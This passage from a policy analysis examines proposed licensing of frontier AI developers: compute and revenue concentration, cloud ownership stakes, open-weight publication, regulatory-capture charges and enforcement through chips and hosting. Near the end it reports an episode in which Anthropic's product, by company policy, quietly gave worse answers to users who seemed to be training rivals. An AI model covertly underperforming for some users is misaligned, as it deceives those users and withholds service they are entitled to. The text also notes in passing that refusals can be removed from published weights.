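Much of this concentration exists without any license. Only the five developers that pass the strict compute test are known to be able to train the largest models, and they would hold the same chips if all five were licensed.

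Measuring how much concentration licensing would add requires counting the developers that a license would exclude. Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Mistral has perhaps 40,000. If the six Chinese developers nearest the frontier split all of China's chips equally, the field of those six, Mistral and the five American developers would have a concentration score of about 1,650. If half of China's chips served other purposes, the score would be about 1,880.

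| Group | Index | Equal-sized companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's field of 12, without licenses | 1,650–1,880 | 5.3–6.0 |
| Five licensees | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| Three licensees | 3,410 | 2.9 |

By this estimate, excluding the Chinese developers and Mistral adds 340 to 570 points, and refusing licenses to Meta and xAI adds another 1,190. The safety pass mark would therefore concentrate the group at least twice as much as excluding all developers outside the United States.

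The first comparison is rougher than the second. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and use smuggled ones, which would lower the score for today's field. But they have trouble gathering many chips in one place. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

If China stayed outside the regime and its companies kept training, they would still compete with the licensees. So the scores of 2,220 and 3,410 describe the whole field only if the regime can stop unlicensed training runs everywhere.

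Even without licensing, the field is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. If compute grew fourfold at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and threefold at the other three developers, the index for the five would rise by roughly 120 points, to about 2,340, by the end of the year. A strict pass mark would add much more at once.

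In May, Epoch AI modeled a deliberately simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Sustaining that growth would take enormous amounts of money, and Epoch AI expects the growth to slow or the economics of the industry to change first.

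Revenue is already more concentrated than compute. Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the revenue of AI startups, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. Even an equal split between the two would give that market a Herfindahl-Hirschman score of at least 3,960. These figures leave out Google and Meta, which aren't startups. Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

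### Who owns the chips

Several of the six licensees rely on the same few companies for compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft would be licensees themselves, while Amazon and Oracle would take part by renting compute to licensees.

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI figures reposted on longform.social, Microsoft owned just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Together, the five companies owned about 71% of a world total of 20 million, which matches Epoch AI's own percentage.

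On these figures, worldwide ownership of AI chips scores between about 1,240 and 1,380, which is below the antitrust line, assuming that no other owner is larger than Oracle. The licensed group is more concentrated than the chip owners because much of the world's AI compute is used for other work, such as choosing posts for social media feeds or serving smaller cloud customers. The five developers probably used less than half of the AI compute running at the end of 2025.

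The index doesn't fully capture how much chip owners matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost no chips. An outage or security failure at one owner, or its decision to keep more chips for itself, could affect two licensees at the same time. But concentrated ownership would also make inspection easier, because inspectors with access to the sites of the five hyperscalers, SpaceX and CoreWeave could see most of the chips that the licensees use.

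### Who owns the developers

Some cloud providers also own shares in the AI developers that rent their computing power. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also has notes that it could convert into more shares under certain conditions, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%.

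Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of March 2026, according to *Three houses three placements* (capefearadvisors). That month OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia and Japan's SoftBank as the main investors, with Microsoft also taking part. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). At the March valuation, $50 billion would buy about 6% of OpenAI.

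| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Supplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6% | Planned to invest $50 billion | Chips to both |
| Google | 13.4% | None known | Chips to both |
| Microsoft | Bought shares at the IPO price | About 27% | Chips to OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Bought shares at the IPO price | A main investor in 2026 | Chips to both, mostly through cloud companies |
| SoftBank | None known | A main investor in 2026 | |

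All five investors are among the 27 applicants. Amazon has invested in both of the leading independent developers and also builds its own models.

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic don't give them control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the strategic partners hold non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google couldn't vote to release a model early or weaken its safeguards. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

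Google's and Amazon's influence would come from contracts instead. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, whether or not it uses the chips. Together, these commitments average about $28 billion a year, four times its reported cloud bill for 2025. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments for compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion.

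The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue this way, compared with 11% in 2023. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and may put their own need for chips first.

OpenAI, by contrast, became less dependent on Microsoft, its largest shareholder, in April 2026, when it won the right to sell all of its services through any cloud company.

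Meta and xAI are tied to other licensees too. Meta has a six-year, $10 billion cloud contract with Google, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, leases data centers to Anthropic and chips to Google. Each of the six licensees is therefore linked to at least one other through shareholding or renting computing infrastructure.

These ties could raise the index by at most as much as a full merger would, which is twice the product of the two companies' shares. If Google controlled Anthropic completely, the index for five licensees would rise by 2 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 1,000 points, to 3,220. For three licensees, it would reach about 5,260, equivalent to 1.9 companies of equal size.

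Google's 13.4% stake carries no voting rights, so the true figures are probably much closer to 2,220 and 3,410. But a licensing body that wanted several independent developers at the frontier would have to examine ownership and leases, which none of the four tests covers. It could count two applicants as one if the same company could cut off both applicants' access to chips.

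## Who would be left out and what follows

Of the 21 applicants that fail at the lenient setting, some lack only a figure or a document. Amazon, for example, could qualify after an inspection. Other exclusions would last longer, and they fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Test that excludes them | What would let them in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable developers with weak safety practice or an unacceptable home state | Meta, xAI; Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Safety practice; for the Chinese companies, also home state at the strict setting | Better frameworks and outside testing; Beijing's consent to inspection |
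| Developers that publish their strongest weights | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral | Model weights, at the strict setting | Keeping those weights private |
| Newcomers and universities | Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | Compute | A provisional license |
| States with neither a developer nor AI chips | Most of the world | None, because nobody there would apply | Membership without a licensee |

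A university doesn't need a license for work below the threshold, and reaching the threshold costs less than one might expect. At the hourly prices used earlier, renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost $11 million to $16 million, and a 10^26 run would cost $110 million to $160 million. These figures cover only the final run. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions and writes that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get access to the best systems.

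Cost has already shut universities out of frontier development, so a license would mostly make it harder for them to return. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants a research commons in which universities, companies and public funders share frontier-scale computing power. The commons would need its own license. It would also have trouble meeting SL3, which lets few people access the model weights, because the commons is meant to let many institutions work on the same model.

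The fourth group would lose more as users than as builders. Their companies and hospitals would depend on models from licensed developers, whose governments could cut them off. After the June restrictions, even Britain, which is much better placed, began assessing how losing American models would harm it, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A letter to readers published that month, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, describes businesses and states hurrying to secure access that nobody else controls.

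Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier developers seats on the board of the international organization they propose, and that organization or a sister body would share safe AI technology. Neither benefit is as dependable as a downloaded model, so a ban on publishing weights would hurt these states more than it would hurt most of the developers it applied to.

### Why a weight-security test rules out publication

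A weight-security test asks how strong an attacker would have to be to get the model. The conflict with open weights follows in a few steps:

1. RAND's lowest level, SL1, requires a developer to stop amateurs. A developer that publishes its weights hands them to amateurs and intelligence agencies alike, so it doesn't reach even SL1 for that model.
2. The first download ends every safeguard that depends on control over access, such as monitoring or withdrawing the model.
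3. Refusals survive the download, but users can remove them.
4. Publication is then acceptable only if the model can't do much harm without its safeguards, or if people can already download something equally capable.
5. A model at the frontier meets neither condition. It is more capable than anything public, and the regime requires a license for it because of what it might be able to do.

RAND's security levels were not meant for open models, as SecurityWeek noted when the report came out. A licensing body could exempt open models, but that would defeat the purpose of the test, because a developer would fail if a skilled spy could steal its model, while another that let anyone download the same model would pass.

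The test doesn't rule out publishing the weights of models behind the frontier. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to protect their models against theft, but the promise doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. A licensing regime could use the same comparison to decide which weights its members may publish.

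The drawback is that developers outside the regime would set the limit. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it made protecting any weaker model less valuable. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would avoid this, but it would stop members from publishing models that are no more dangerous than ones their customers could download from China.

### The case for publishing anyway

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organizations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft hosts on its website. They make three claims that bear on a license. Outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws. Startups, universities and public institutions can build on it without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. Closed models can also be stolen or misused, so a world that relies on a few of them has a few points where everything can fail at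 once.

The claim about scrutiny has good support. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some safety research, including some of the institute's own, requires access to the weights. But a developer may not have examined its own model just because researchers are free to. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices they had proposed for open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

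Amodei replied to concerns about concentration in a post on X in August. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that open weights only shift power toward whoever has the most chips. He is right about training, since a downloaded model doesn't give anyone the means to build the next one, and largely right about serving millions of users. The argument is much weaker for a hospital that runs one model on its own machines.

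The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control a model's weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly, but much less plausible for biological weapons. In a statement published by Anthropic three days after the letter, Amodei warned that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when everything goes well.

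Low cost also helps both attackers and defenders. By AISI's figures, one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models got less far, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with them.

A mistaken refusal to let a developer publish model weights delays users by some months until the regulator reverses it, but a mistaken publication can't be reversed. This difference justifies testing before release but not a permanent ban. In 2024 the American telecommunications agency NTIA considered official review before the release of weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness instead of a choice between full release and none.

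AISI found that leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier on its cyber tests. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Defenders with access to the closed models can use the gap to fix the vulnerabilities those models find. A license could build in such a delay by letting a developer publish a model only after a set period, provided that testers had tried it with its refusals removed.

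### The capture charge

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Kahn reports that by August 2026 Sacks had a more specific version of his argument. He compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Models would wait in line for approval, he argued, while Chinese developers carried on without the same constraints. He also said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while his own side thinks it is too powerful to centralize, a description of the disagreement that many open-weight developers would accept.

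The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only wealthy companies could pay for independent testing, and that suppressing open models would hurt smaller firms that can't afford to train their own.

Amodei's main answer is that the rules he supports exempt small companies. In the August post, he pointed to the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law. He also wrote that the testing Anthropic had proposed to the government would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind them, and that slowing only the best models would help everyone catching up. He thinks fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect people who would do badly under mob justice.

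Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison supports having safety rules in general, but it doesn't fit a frontier license well, because a new restaurant needs a kitchen and a permit but its owner doesn't have to prove they have already run a large restaurant.

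According to Lawfare, startups also dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden of complying, possibly because a large customer with legal duties may pass those duties on to its suppliers. A license that required revenue above the same threshold would exclude startups below it instead of exempting them.

Testing costs are a weaker objection at this scale. Renting the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run costs more than $100 million, so a company that can train such a model can probably pay testers. Governments could also pay. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year, roughly half the rent for one such run, would give CAISI a robust testing capacity, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

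### Which criteria would bind the leaders

The charge is easier to judge one criterion at a time. A criterion that the leading companies already meet costs them nothing and keeps others out, so it needs a particularly good safety reason. The table compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with everyone else:

| Criterion | Do the three meet it now? | Whom it would keep out |
| --- | --- | --- |
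| A past run above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Yes, on estimates at the higher figure | Newcomers and universities |
| Published framework and security commitments | Yes | Mistral, most Chinese developers and most startups, until they write them |
| Outside testing and a C in the safety index | Yes, two of them narrowly | Meta, xAI and every ungraded company |
| Strongest weights kept private | Yes | Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai |
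| Outside confirmation of SL3 | No | Everyone, for now |
| Home state open to outside inspection | No | Everyone, for now |

Of the criteria, past compute best fits the charge of favoring incumbents. The first companies to reach the frontier have already met it, and it gives inspectors little evidence of whether an applicant is careful. A licensing regime could replace it with the provisional license suggested earlier with almost no loss of safety.

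The publication rule is harder to judge. The safety reason for it would hold even if Anthropic didn't exist, but the rule would also remove the cheapest competitors of companies that sell access to closed models, though most of those companies haven't asked for it. Of the six developers that pass at the lenient setting, only Anthropic didn't sign the open-weight letter, if SpaceX's signature counts for xAI. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to take both sides, since OpenAI backs investment in open models while selling closed ones.

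Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with startups and academic projects exempt. But if testers judged open models without their removable safeguards, as they should, the strongest ones might fail every time. This would amount to a ban for their developers, though one based on test results. Amodei mentions new training methods that might make open models safer, and the licensing regime could help pay for that research to answer the charge of regulatory capture.

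One episode supports the critics. Konwinski recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy that let its product give worse answers, without saying so, to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. A company that could do this to rivals shouldn't also have a say in their license applications.

Some criteria, above all confirmed security, would burden the leading developers because they would have to work to meet them. A power to block releases or slow training would burden them even more, and it would first affect whoever was ahead. Legislators have mostly avoided such measures. CSIS found that the American state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the strictest ones failed. Regulatory capture can happen this way without a plot. If legislators adopt the easy criteria and reject the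 hard ones, the licensing regime will protect the leaders whatever Amodei's motives are.

### Developers that carry on without a license

A license refusal stops a developer only if someone can enforce it. The United States could stop xAI's training runs in Memphis, but it has no such power over a data center in Inner Mongolia.

The American framework of August 2026 already has this gap. It relies on developers to submit closed models voluntarily and states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted there, said it was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. As a result, some of the models the government worries about most are released without its review.

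An international regime without China would repeat this on a larger scale. If inspections delayed every licensed release by three months and no others, the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured would shrink to between one and four months. It would probably shrink by less, because some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, so delaying those models would delay them too. But the licensed companies would still bear the delay, and the public would get only part of the protection.

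A regime that admitted China but let open-weight developers stay outside would have a similar problem. Users can reach an unlicensed developer's closed model only through the developer's servers, which a member state can block, but they can run open weights without those servers.

If members forbade only their own developers to publish, they might also lose the open-weight market to China. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. Mistral, Nvidia and Reflection AI would lose their main selling point, and their customers could quickly switch to Qwen or Kimi. This is the strongest reason to prefer the relative limit on publication, at least until the main outsiders join.

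### Chips and markets as leverage

Supporters of licensing answer that outsiders can't carry on for long without chips and customers. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to build models stronger than America's without American hardware. Evidence from the past two years suggests that denying chips slows developers and works best against the largest training runs.

If the 100,000 or so chips thought to have been smuggled into China in 2024 were all H100s, they could complete about 27 runs of 10^25 FLOP in three months but not a single run of 3 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore be nearly impossible to enforce by controlling chips alone. A threshold above 10^26 would be much easier to enforce, and the November 2026 rule on rented data centers makes runs that large harder still. The rule has already led Moonshot to expect longer gaps between models.

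Smuggled chips, Huawei's own chips and distillation all weaken export controls. The U.S. Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now Z.ai, by adding it to the Entity List in January 2025, but Z.ai still produced the leading open-weight model of June 2026.

Chips have worked better as a reward, as when G42 accepted American conditions to get them. Beijing is unlikely to accept such terms for the whole country, but smaller states and companies might, which would leave unlicensed developers with fewer places to rent chips.

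Restrictions on market access have a shorter record in AI. Just Security cites two American precedents from other industries. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in January 2025 it barred connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian technology. Unlike a downloaded model, both products depend on a continuing link to a supplier for updates or parts.

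Hosting is a better target because many businesses use open models through cloud companies. Moonshot requires any provider with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling Kimi K3 as a service, evidently because it hopes to earn money from hosting. If members barred their cloud companies from hosting unlicensed models, they would cut off that income and much of the commercial use, though a determined attacker would still have the model file.

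The members' own companies would resist. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that many companies prefer Chinese models to stronger but more expensive American ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and had turned instead to technical defenses and limits on government purchasing. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*) predicted that a ban would expose American weaknesses without halting China's progress. They have an interest in saying so, but Washington's hesitation suggests that some American officials also doubt a ban would be worthwhile.

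Trager and colleagues would let a small group of states start and add others later. This is workable if the first members apply the expensive criteria only to models well ahead of what outsiders can build, and use chips and hosting to preserve that lead. Amodei accepts that testing would eventually have to include China. He thinks a narrow agreement on AI and biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would hurt China as well. Such an agreement could cover open weights from the start, since neither government could recall a released model after someone had learned from it how to make a virus.
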